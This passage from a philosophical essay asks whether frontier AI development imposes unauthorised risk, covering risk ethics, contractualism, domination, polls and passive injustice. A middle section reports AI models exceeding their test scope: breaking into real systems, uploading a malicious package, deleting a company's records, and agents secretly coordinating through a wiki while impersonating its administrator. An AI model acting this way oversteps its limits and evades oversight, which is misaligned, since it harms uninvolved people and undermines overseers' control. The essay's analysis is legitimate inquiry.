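Catastrophes are a problem for the test. Exchanges of risk are fair partly because gains and losses even out over time. Hansson gives the example of a region where compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, about 100 people a year who would otherwise have died will actually survive. He notes that nothing comparable happens with a nuclear war. A person also can't be compensated for bearing a risk if it kills both her and everyone who owed her something in return.

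The test also does not specify who decides. A company could share its profits generously with the whole world and still decide in a private meeting how much danger the world should bear.

### Justifiability to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is permissible if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's objections one at a time, without adding them up. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that they would save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache. When an action is risky, they must also decide whether to compare the objections people have before anyone knows who will suffer or those they will have once the outcome is known.

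Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares objections before anyone knows who will be harmed. In an example of his that Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a life in full health scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives each child an expected score of 8 and the second gives each 9.99. Frick chooses the second, because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it for her, whichever child she was. Contractualists who look at the outcome choose the first, because about a thousand children will die if everyone gets the second, and dying gives a child a stronger objection than losing the use of a leg.

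Frick's approach permits careful driving, at least where everyone gains more from roads than they lose from the danger. Judging the risk by its outcomes seems to rule this out, since some pedestrian will certainly die, which is worse than any driver's inconvenience. This is a good reason to prefer Frick's approach, but that approach also has awkward results.

Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. A bystander must let him either shoot the one hostage whose box is not bulletproof, or shoot at the other 25, whose injuries would permanently lower their scores from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that the bystander should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage might be the one in the weak box. Every hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if that person is killed and about 9.52 if she is spared, so Frick's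 approach requires the bystander to let the villain kill her. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make a difference. Endörfer adds that the approach fails to explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive compensation.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes to discount people's objections only for objective chance, not for ignorance. Once a company has trained an AI system, whether it will turn on people may depend largely on undiscovered facts about the system, just as the outcome in the villain case depends on how he has already filled his boxes. A low estimate of the danger might then reflect only what the engineers do not know, and on Steuwer's view it would do little to weaken the objections of people whom the system would in fact kill.

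Refusing to add up objections has a stranger consequence for extinction. Suppose one technology gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, so about 8,000 people will almost certainly die. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once and will almost certainly kill nobody. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, so on Frick's approach the objections are equally weak, and the possibility of human extinction adds nothing to the case against the second technology.

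Under contractualism, it matters more who benefits. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 2% chance of death in return for AI systems that could find a cure. A healthy child in a safe country has much less to gain, and contractualism requires that developers be able to justify the risk to her. But it doesn't require them to actually explain the risk to her parents or listen to their reply.

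### Freedom from unchecked power

Maheshwari and Nyholm think that existing theories pay too little attention to power. They begin with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". Their other example is janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices in March 2020, whose employers had them clean rooms without telling them that people with Covid-19 had used those rooms.

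Maheshwari and Nyholm describe both as cases of domination. They take the term from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not living at someone else's mercy. Following Philip Pettit, they hold that one person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A company likewise dominates the people it endangers if it alone decides how much danger they face and answers to nobody for the decision. The domination is worse if they cannot easily get away.

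Ordinary driving mostly passes this test, since drivers endanger one another on roughly equal terms and the law punishes the reckless. But someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this may involve a little domination, which the benefits outweigh. The same paper also suggests that a dominating risk is probably impermissible whatever its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. The sensible position is that unchecked power matters in proportion to the harm it could do. On this view, throwing a frisbee needs no licence because the harm is usually no worse than a pair of broken glasses.

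The account also does not fit babies well, because they do not yet have the kind of independence that domination takes away. A parent who smokes beside a baby must wrong it in some other way. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that imposing a risk can be wrong for several reasons.

This test best supports the premise that imposing a grave risk without authorisation is unjust. A company could satisfy Hansson or Frick without consulting anybody, but it cannot free people from its unchecked power by treating them well or paying them. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend giving people a role in decisions about the risks they face, and creating institutions that check those who impose the risks. Hansson's demand for fairness is still necessary, because a majority could decide in an orderly vote to put a dangerous factory beside a minority.

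### Häggström's argument for collective consent

Häggström reaches a similar conclusion about AI by starting from consent. He imagines a taxi driver who asks to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger, he thinks, would refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5, the company's next model. Both have to weigh a benefit against a chance of losing something worth far more.

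Häggström notes three differences. Nobody knows the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and unlike the driver, Altman didn't ask. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation of restraint than the driver has. The failure to ask clearly does, but the other two are less clear, since an unknown probability might be far below 1%, and a powerful AI model could do much more good than arriving five minutes early. Häggström's case is stronger if developers have to show in advance that the risk is small, as he thinks they should, since a driver who had no idea whether his car could clear the gap would hardly be entitled to assume that it could.

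OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards and everyone survived, but that does not show that the release was acceptable. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, she has been lucky, and most people would still think she acted wrongly. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. The test went ahead even though the physicists who had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere were not certain that it couldn't. They thought it very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" in their report.

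To find out how small the risk would have to be, Häggström starts with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat the figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If they count too, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> amounts to trillions, and taking such calculations literally would rule out even ordinary acts like crossing a street.

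Häggström therefore rests his case on people who are alive now. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives contractualists a possible further reason to do the same. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a man, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues for destroying the box, because we owe justification to people who actually exist, and the box may be empty.

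The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much larger risk. He uses "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström does not state his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits in percentage terms. He admits that others may dispute this judgement.

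He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. After 35 releases, this chance falls below half for the first time, to about 49.3%, making extinction more likely than survival. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

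This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the risk from each release is independent. If the danger came from a flaw that all the models might share, surviving the first ten releases would be some evidence that the flaw was absent, and the total risk would grow more slowly. That evidence would be weaker if later models were much more powerful than earlier ones. Several companies release models, and each may consider its own contribution acceptable while none takes responsibility for the total. Only an authority with power over all of them could set a single limit on the total risk.

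Häggström calls for collective democratic consent instead of the individual informed consent used in medicine, because giving each person a veto would block such projects and anything weaker would leave some people exposed who never agreed. In his view, the companies would need this consent even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He thinks getting it would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

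Few technologies have met that standard, and air travel did not. Justice seems to require less. For example, a legislature accountable to voters could pass a law under which an agency decides which risks to allow after hearing from the people in danger. Even this would leave out foreigners, since American voters cannot consent on behalf of Bolivians. Authorising a worldwide risk would probably require an international agreement, which Häggström wants to follow soon after strict regulation in the United States.

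### The developer's act and the state's failure

When a company endangers the public without authorisation, the company may act unjustly by creating the danger, and the state may act unjustly by failing to govern it. These two injustices often occur together, but not always. A company that secretly breaks a strict and well-enforced safety law acts unjustly even though the law is just. In a country without such a law, a scrupulous company may take every precaution a good regulator would demand, but its position is like the kind master's, because the public is safe only as long as the company stays scrupulous.

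Both injustices may have been present in Arizona. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, companies moved their tests there from California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. The companies chose to experiment on public streets, and the state let them make that choice alone. If Google had withdrawn its cars, another company could have brought in its own, and the residents would have had no more say than before.

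The natural duty of justice applies more directly to the state's failure than to a company's recklessness. If a state has no fair procedure for approving grave risks, it lacks a just institution, and citizens who campaign for one are helping to establish it, as the duty requires. A company that recklessly endangers people violates a different natural duty, its own duty not to injure others. A nurse or a farmer would have a duty to act against that violation only if the duty of justice also included frustrating other people's wrongs, as Delmas thinks it does.

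The state's failure is also easier to establish. To show that a company acted unjustly in releasing a model, a critic may have to estimate the danger and compare it with the benefits, and experts disagree widely about both. To establish the state's failure, she needs to show only that the danger is serious enough for somebody accountable to assess it, and that nobody accountable has the power to do so. Uncertainty about the size of the risk may even strengthen the complaint against the state, although it weakens the complaint against the company.

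The gravity of the danger still matters, since no state acts unjustly by leaving frisbees unregulated. Regulating a technology is not always enough, because the rules may address other dangers. In March 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticised existing rules for dealing with separate problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety, and not treating AI as a threat to human existence. A government's failure to protect people from asteroids is different, because it does not leave anyone at the mercy of another person's decision. For a duty about institutions, the premise about unauthorised risk is therefore best stated as a claim about states. A state commits a serious injustice if it lets some people impose a grave risk on others without any procedure that those others have reason to accept.

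## Whether AI development imposes risk without authorisation

Whether governments commit this injustice by permitting frontier AI depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether anything those governments have done counts as approving the danger. Researchers have little solid evidence about the danger but much more about public opinion, mostly from polls in the United States.

### How grave the risk is

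Most published estimates of the risk are opinions, and they vary with how the question is asked. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should have been lower. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the survey's forecasts of when AI will match human abilities and warns that such forecasts are sensitive to framing.

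Company leaders have been no more precise. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a phrase that could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction. A year later, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a number of industry researchers and leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls the science of this risk nascent, "to put it generously", and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months.

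METR has also reviewed in detail Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misalignment, which means AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend. In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated this danger "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because Anthropic's models still had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR thought the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

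The finding is good news about the models of July 2026, but it depends on their limited capabilities, so it offers little reassurance about a project whose purpose is to make models more capable. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the related danger that AI could speed up the building of more powerful AI. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

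Some AI models have already harmed outsiders. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target and deleted some of its records.

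Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

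The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

None of this came close to a catastrophe. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found that the models had not tried to conceal anything or pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and they were running without the safeguards that come with its public products. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, but two later models were willing only about 30% of the time. More worryingly, Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. If a company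 cannot predict that its model will attack strangers' computers, its assurances about much more capable models deserve limited trust.

The complaint against the state requires only that the danger be serious enough that somebody accountable should assess it. Frontier AI surely meets that condition, since the developers' own leaders call the danger urgent and outside reviewers cannot confirm that the safeguards work. This holds even though the evidence does not establish any particular probability of catastrophe, and a sceptic may reasonably think 5% far too high.

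### What the public has approved

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too quick. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same overall figure, 63%, for February 2026.

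People can dislike the pace of AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. But about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

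Pollsters have found more opposition when they ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. At the end of October, Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) that more than half of American voters opposed companies building it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and few people like to say they oppose proof of safety. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development that would manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

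Other answers are more favourable to AI. In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, 49.5% of Americans rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and about two-thirds thought AI would let humanity go beyond its present limits. But in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

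Americans would probably approve of some AI development if it went more slowly and someone other than the companies controlled it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, adults wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how the most advanced AI develops, with the companies in fourth place. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

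A poll cannot authorise a risk or refuse to authorise it. Respondents answer quickly, are not bound by what they say, and often have never considered the question before. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down might change her mind after hearing that a slower country could lose a war. The polls are better evidence of whether elected governments are doing what voters want, and the American government mostly isn't doing what voters want on AI.

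The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement had more than 133,000 signatories by early 2026, according to Rost. Because they chose to sign, their number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

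The statement's two conditions are separate, so the prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. That goes further than the premise about unauthorised risk, which would give little reason to object if the danger were negligible. The statement also leaves open how to establish that the public had bought in. A referendum, an act of Congress and a favourable poll would be very different tests, and only the first two could authorise anything. Because the statement concerns superintelligence, someone could sign it and still find the AI systems now on sale acceptable.

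### The case that governments have authorised it

On one view, a government authorises an activity when it knows about the danger and leaves the activity legal. Democracies seldom vote on a technology before people start using it. People built cars without a referendum because no law stopped them, and legislatures added speed limits and driving tests as they learned about the effects of cars.

American politicians know about the danger from AI. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) described to the senators an incident involving OpenAI's systems and wider patterns across the industry. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has publicly resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.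 Whether or not that reason is good, he is an elected official who has taken a position that voters can judge.

The polls do not refute this argument. Governments raise unpopular taxes and sign unpopular treaties, and in a democracy a majority does not usually suffer an injustice just because its view did not prevail. Rawls held that political power is legitimate when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. A citizen may endorse the American constitution and still think the President's AI policy is foolish.

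Replying that the experts know better would not help much, because superior knowledge does not give someone the right to rule. Rost describes the mistake of thinking it does, which the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". People usually raise this point against technocrats, but it also applies to researchers who want to override an elected government because they think it has underestimated a danger. They have the right to warn the government and to campaign against it at the next election.

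Defenders of the present policy can add that people have chosen to use AI. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Americans were using AI more than before. Many expect it to bring scientific advances, which gives them a reason to accept a procedure that lets companies move quickly. Authorisation requires only a procedure that people have reason to accept, so defenders could say that ordinary democratic politics, with its delays and compromises, is the procedure we have.

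This is a strong argument, and it shows that the absence of a special vote on AI does very little to prove that the risks are unauthorised. It is most convincing for AI products already on sale, whose faults lawmakers can observe and correct as they did with cars, and less convincing for systems that might cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct them.

### Why permission may not be enough

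A legislature's silence about a danger amounts to a decision only if the legislature had a realistic opportunity to examine the danger and could have said no. Similarly, a landlord who never answers a tenant's letter about storing fireworks in the cellar has not approved the plan, and certainly not on behalf of the neighbours. Rost explains that delegating power to a central bank or a regulator works in a democracy because the legislature or the voters can monitor that body, assess its performance and take the power back. A hearing helps lawmakers monitor AI companies, but it does not make anyone responsible for deciding how much risk those companies may create.

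Laws that require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents, as California's does, also fall short of authorisation, because they inform the public about a risk without requiring anyone to approve it. The President's opposition to a slowdown is closer to an actual decision. But competition with China is a reason to accept some risk, and nobody can judge whether it is a good enough reason without knowing roughly how large the risk is.

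#### Lobbying

Lobbying does not by itself invalidate a legislature's decisions, since doctors and trade unions lobby too. The objection to it is more serious when a company misinforms lawmakers about the danger it is creating. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI safety rules. Calvin says the company wrote to Congress that the break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew from that position. He also says it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

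Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled both matters better, but points out that the company also supported California's safety law and argued for a stronger version. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The evidence therefore does not show that the industry has simply bought its freedom from regulation. The letter is still troubling, because senators who relied on it would have misunderstood the incidents they were considering. And if the companies think regulation has fallen behind, it is odd to treat the existing rules as a considered judgement that the risk is acceptable.

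#### Public ignorance

Few voters understand how a nuclear reactor works, but this does not make nuclear power unauthorised, because they rely on inspectors who do understand it and who answer to the government. With frontier AI, the people who inspect the systems often depend on the companies' permission. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as Jurkovic and colleagues disclose, though it removed nothing from the review. METR's staff saw a great deal of confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redaction still leaves citizens relying on the judgement of a private organisation they did not appoint.

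The public may also learn about incidents late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's systems took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work on tasks together, and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months before it became public in September 2026. Anyone who voted in the meantime could not have taken it into account.

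Cotra argues that no company has published safety claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that outside scientists know too little to take part properly in setting standards. She adds that outsiders could be harmed as badly as the companies' employees but stand to gain much less from moving quickly. Their absence from standard-setting is therefore a problem of fairness as well as knowledge. Rawls thought that citizens should be able to understand why their government uses its power as it does, but much of the relevant evidence on frontier AI is secret.

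#### Using AI

Buying a product does not mean accepting every risk of making it, just as buying petrol does not mean approving of an oil company's plan to drill under a neighbour's house. Quinnipiac found in the same poll that Americans were using AI more and that their views of it were getting worse. According to Gallup, young adults have also become more negative about AI even as they adopt it. Some of them probably use it because their employers or teachers expect them to.

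Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by refusing to use AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction as someone who uses one every day, so the user's choice cannot count as the farmer's consent.

#### People in other countries

Even a perfectly informed Congress would answer only to Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The leading Chinese developers answer to a government that its citizens cannot vote out, so the argument from elections does not apply to them. Other countries' parliaments can do little about American or Chinese developers. The British House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, as Rost notes, but it cannot stop a company from training a model in California.

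Foreigners have little reason to accept the American President's decision to risk their lives so that the United States stays ahead of China, even if the President were better informed and politics in Washington were cleaner. A defender might reply that states constantly create risks for foreigners, for example by burning coal, and that these should be settled through international politics. But governments have not yet agreed on a procedure for settling the risks of frontier AI.

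#### Children and future people

Public decisions that affect children can be authorised even though children cannot vote. Parents and governments often accept risks for them, as when they vaccinate a baby. Adults have this authority because they are supposed to use it for the child's benefit. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation that her daughter needs, but not to one that would mainly benefit the surgeon. An elected government could therefore authorise AI risk on behalf of children if it had seriously considered whether the risk was good for them. A policy that it adopted mainly to beat a rival country would be harder to defend to them.

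The objection is harder to apply to people who are not yet born. If AI killed everyone, the people who would otherwise have lived later would never exist, and it is unclear whether anyone can wrong a person who never exists. The objection is clearer if humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. People born afterwards would then live under conditions that an earlier generation had risked imposing on them, with no chance to object. Since they can never vote on decisions made before their birth, authorisation in their case must mean that present institutions take proper account of their interests.

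### If the risk is small or the authorisation partial

If the risk turns out to be small, much depends on how small. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, fifty times lower than the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be about eight million. A state that let private companies take such a risk without any accountable assessment would still commit a serious injustice. If the chance were closer to one in a trillion, the premise about AI would be false with respect to extinction. Governments would still have reason to regulate break-ins and other ordinary harms, but these harms would not support the claim that AI companies were gravely endangering everyone.

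Nobody yet knows whether the risk is small, so the possibility that it is does not excuse the lack of an assessment. That possibility does affect what citizens should ask for. Someone who thinks the risk is probably negligible may see no reason to halt development, but she still has good reason to want an independent body with access to the evidence, which could confirm her view at modest cost. If a competent and accountable body did confirm it, she would have no further complaint.

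AI development is probably best described as partly authorised. Americans have some say over AI through elections, while Kenyans have almost none. Lawmakers have a fair idea of what chatbots do, but know much less about the systems that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered such systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot exercise in which the companies took part, not an inspection by a public authority. American democracy can therefore reasonably be said to have authorised, at least roughly, the sale of current AI products to Americans, but it has not authorised exposing the whole world to the risks of much more powerful ones.

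If that is right, the injustice is that part of the authorisation is missing, and a duty of justice would require people to help supply it. This need not mean opposing AI. Congress might, for example, examine the evidence properly and vote to let companies go ahead at a stated level of risk. Americans who disagreed could still think the decision reckless and campaign to reverse it, but they could no longer complain that nobody accountable to them had made it. Kenyans could still make that complaint until their own government had some part in the decision.

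## Asteroids, pandemics and the line between misfortune and injustice

People have grounds to complain that a risk was not authorised only when somebody is creating it. Nobody thinks the risk from asteroids needs a legislature's approval, for example. This idea underlies the sixth premise of the argument about AI, which says that natural hazards involve no injustice and so create no duty of justice to act against them.

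The premise could mean at least three things. In the strong version, justice requires nothing of us regarding natural hazards, so people who guard against them act from beneficence or self-interest, and a citizen has no reason of justice to care whether her government looks for asteroids. In the middle version, justice requires institutions to protect people from these hazards, but citizens have no wrongdoer to resist. In the weak version, natural hazards differ from AI only until officials neglect to protect the public.

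### What Rawls says about natural facts

Rawls made his remark about natural talents in reply to the fatalistic argument that no society can be just, because nature distributes talents unjustly and this injustice carries over into every society. He noticed that people sometimes use such reasoning as an excuse for ignoring injustice, as if refusing to accept it were like being unable to accept death. He answered that natural facts are not unjust, and that "what is just and unjust is the way that institutions deal with these facts". An aristocracy is unjust because it uses the accident of birth to decide who belongs to a privileged class. People need not resign themselves to this, because a social system consists of human actions and they can change it.

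The first half of this answer supports the strong version of the premise, but the second half undermines it. Although an asteroid's orbit is a natural fact, whether anyone watches for it depends on people. But unlike an aristocracy, a government that ignores asteroids gives nobody a privilege and leaves rich and poor in much the same danger, so one might think it foolish rather than unjust.

Rawls has another principle for matters in which everyone's interests coincide. His "principle of the common interest" ranks institutions by how effectively they secure the conditions that all citizens need to pursue their aims. He applies it to public health and safety and to national defence in a just war, and it applies equally to asteroids and epidemics. But an institution can rank below another without being unjust. A country with slower ambulances than its neighbour, for example, doesn't necessarily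 wrong anyone. The principle doesn't specify how poor protection must be to count as unjust.

### How misfortune becomes injustice

In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), the political theorist Judith Shklar observes that people always find it easier to see misfortune than injustice in the suffering of others. She blames this partly on what she calls the normal model of justice, on which an injustice occurs only when someone breaks a rule, and any other suffering is bad luck. Shklar thinks this model leaves out passive injustice, an idea she takes from Cicero, who held that anyone who could prevent or oppose a wrong and doesn't is also guilty of wrong.

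Passive injustice means something different for citizens and for officials. In *Giving Injustice Its Due*, an early version of the book's first chapter, Shklar's passively unjust citizens fail to oppose wrongs that other people commit. They ignore a neighbour who beats his wife, or keep quiet while a cashier short-changes an old man. An official can be passively unjust even when no one else has done wrong, and one of her examples is a ruler who does nothing to prevent or mitigate natural disasters.

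On Shklar's account, a citizen who ignores an asteroid is not passively unjust, because the asteroid wrongs nobody. But if officials neglect the asteroid, they commit a wrong, and citizens who keep quiet about it are passively unjust. A natural hazard can therefore give citizens a duty of justice when their government fails to address it. Shklar separates this duty from the Samaritan's, since it belongs to citizenship and not to charity. But she limits passive injustice to people's failures as citizens, so it cannot explain why a Chilean should do anything about American neglect, which Rawls's natural duty of justice is better suited to explain.

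The line between misfortune and injustice also moves. *Injustice and the Victim's Voice* (Yack 1991) quotes Shklar's remark that what people treat as unavoidable often depends on technology and ideology. In 1908 an object from space exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. If it had exploded over St Petersburg, nobody could reasonably have blamed the Tsar. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. If an asteroid destroyed a city today after the government had cancelled the telescope that would have found it in time, the survivors would have a grievance that nobody could have had in 1908.

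Shklar calls "It could not be helped" the favourite evasion of passively unjust citizens. People often speak of advanced AI in much the same way, as something that is coming whatever anyone does. One company may well be unable to prevent it by stopping, because its rivals would carry on. But governments acting together could stop all of them, so AI is not a natural hazard.

Shklar recommends listening to victims first when deciding whether something was a misfortune or an injustice. Officials have an interest in calling it a misfortune, and their view already dominates public decisions. Yack accepts that victims sometimes look for a culprit where there is none, but thinks they also notice harms that nobody else would see. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be few victims left to ask. Shklar reminds us that we are all potential victims, which suggests listening to people in danger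 before they are harmed.

In De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19*, Shklar's German translator Hannes Bajohr applies her idea to the pandemic. Even if people did not create the virus, he argues, governments were passively unjust when they played down the danger, responded slowly or carried out life-saving measures carelessly. He includes deeper failures, such as a rich country's refusal to provide healthcare, or working conditions that made people choose between their safety and their job. These criticisms are reasonable, but his further claim that there are no real natural disasters is an exaggeration. A large comet could arrive from the outer solar system with a few months' warning, too late for any existing technology to divert it. The impact would be nobody's fault, though a government might then distribute food unfairly.

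It is harder to say how much protection people may expect. Shklar thinks no rule could settle this and that the answer is always a political judgement. One of her stories shows why that judgement can go against the victim. A shopper short-changed by $2.50 goes to a court that does not hear cases worth less than $5. The voters have chosen to spend their taxes on schools and sewage works instead of more court staff. Shklar thinks the shopper has every reason to feel he has suffered an injustice, but she also thinks the court acted properly.

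American spending on finding and diverting dangerous asteroids raises the same question. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed the target by a wide margin, and in 2022 it proposed delaying a new asteroid-hunting telescope by about two years to help pay for other missions. Exploring other planets is a weaker excuse than building schools. But astronomers had already found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, the size that could cause a global catastrophe, so the delay was probably a poor decision rather than a serious injustice. If they had found none of these, NASA's decision to put other missions first would be much harder to defend.

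### Rights against standard threats

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) comes closer to offering a standard. Shue holds that having a right to something means being able to demand that society guarantee it against "standard threats", roughly the ordinary and predictable dangers to it. In the first chapter, *Security and Subsistence*, he argues that people have basic rights to physical security and to minimal subsistence, which includes clean air and water, food, shelter and minimal preventive public health care. If Shue is right, people have a right to some protection from infectious disease, whether the disease came from a bat or a laboratory.

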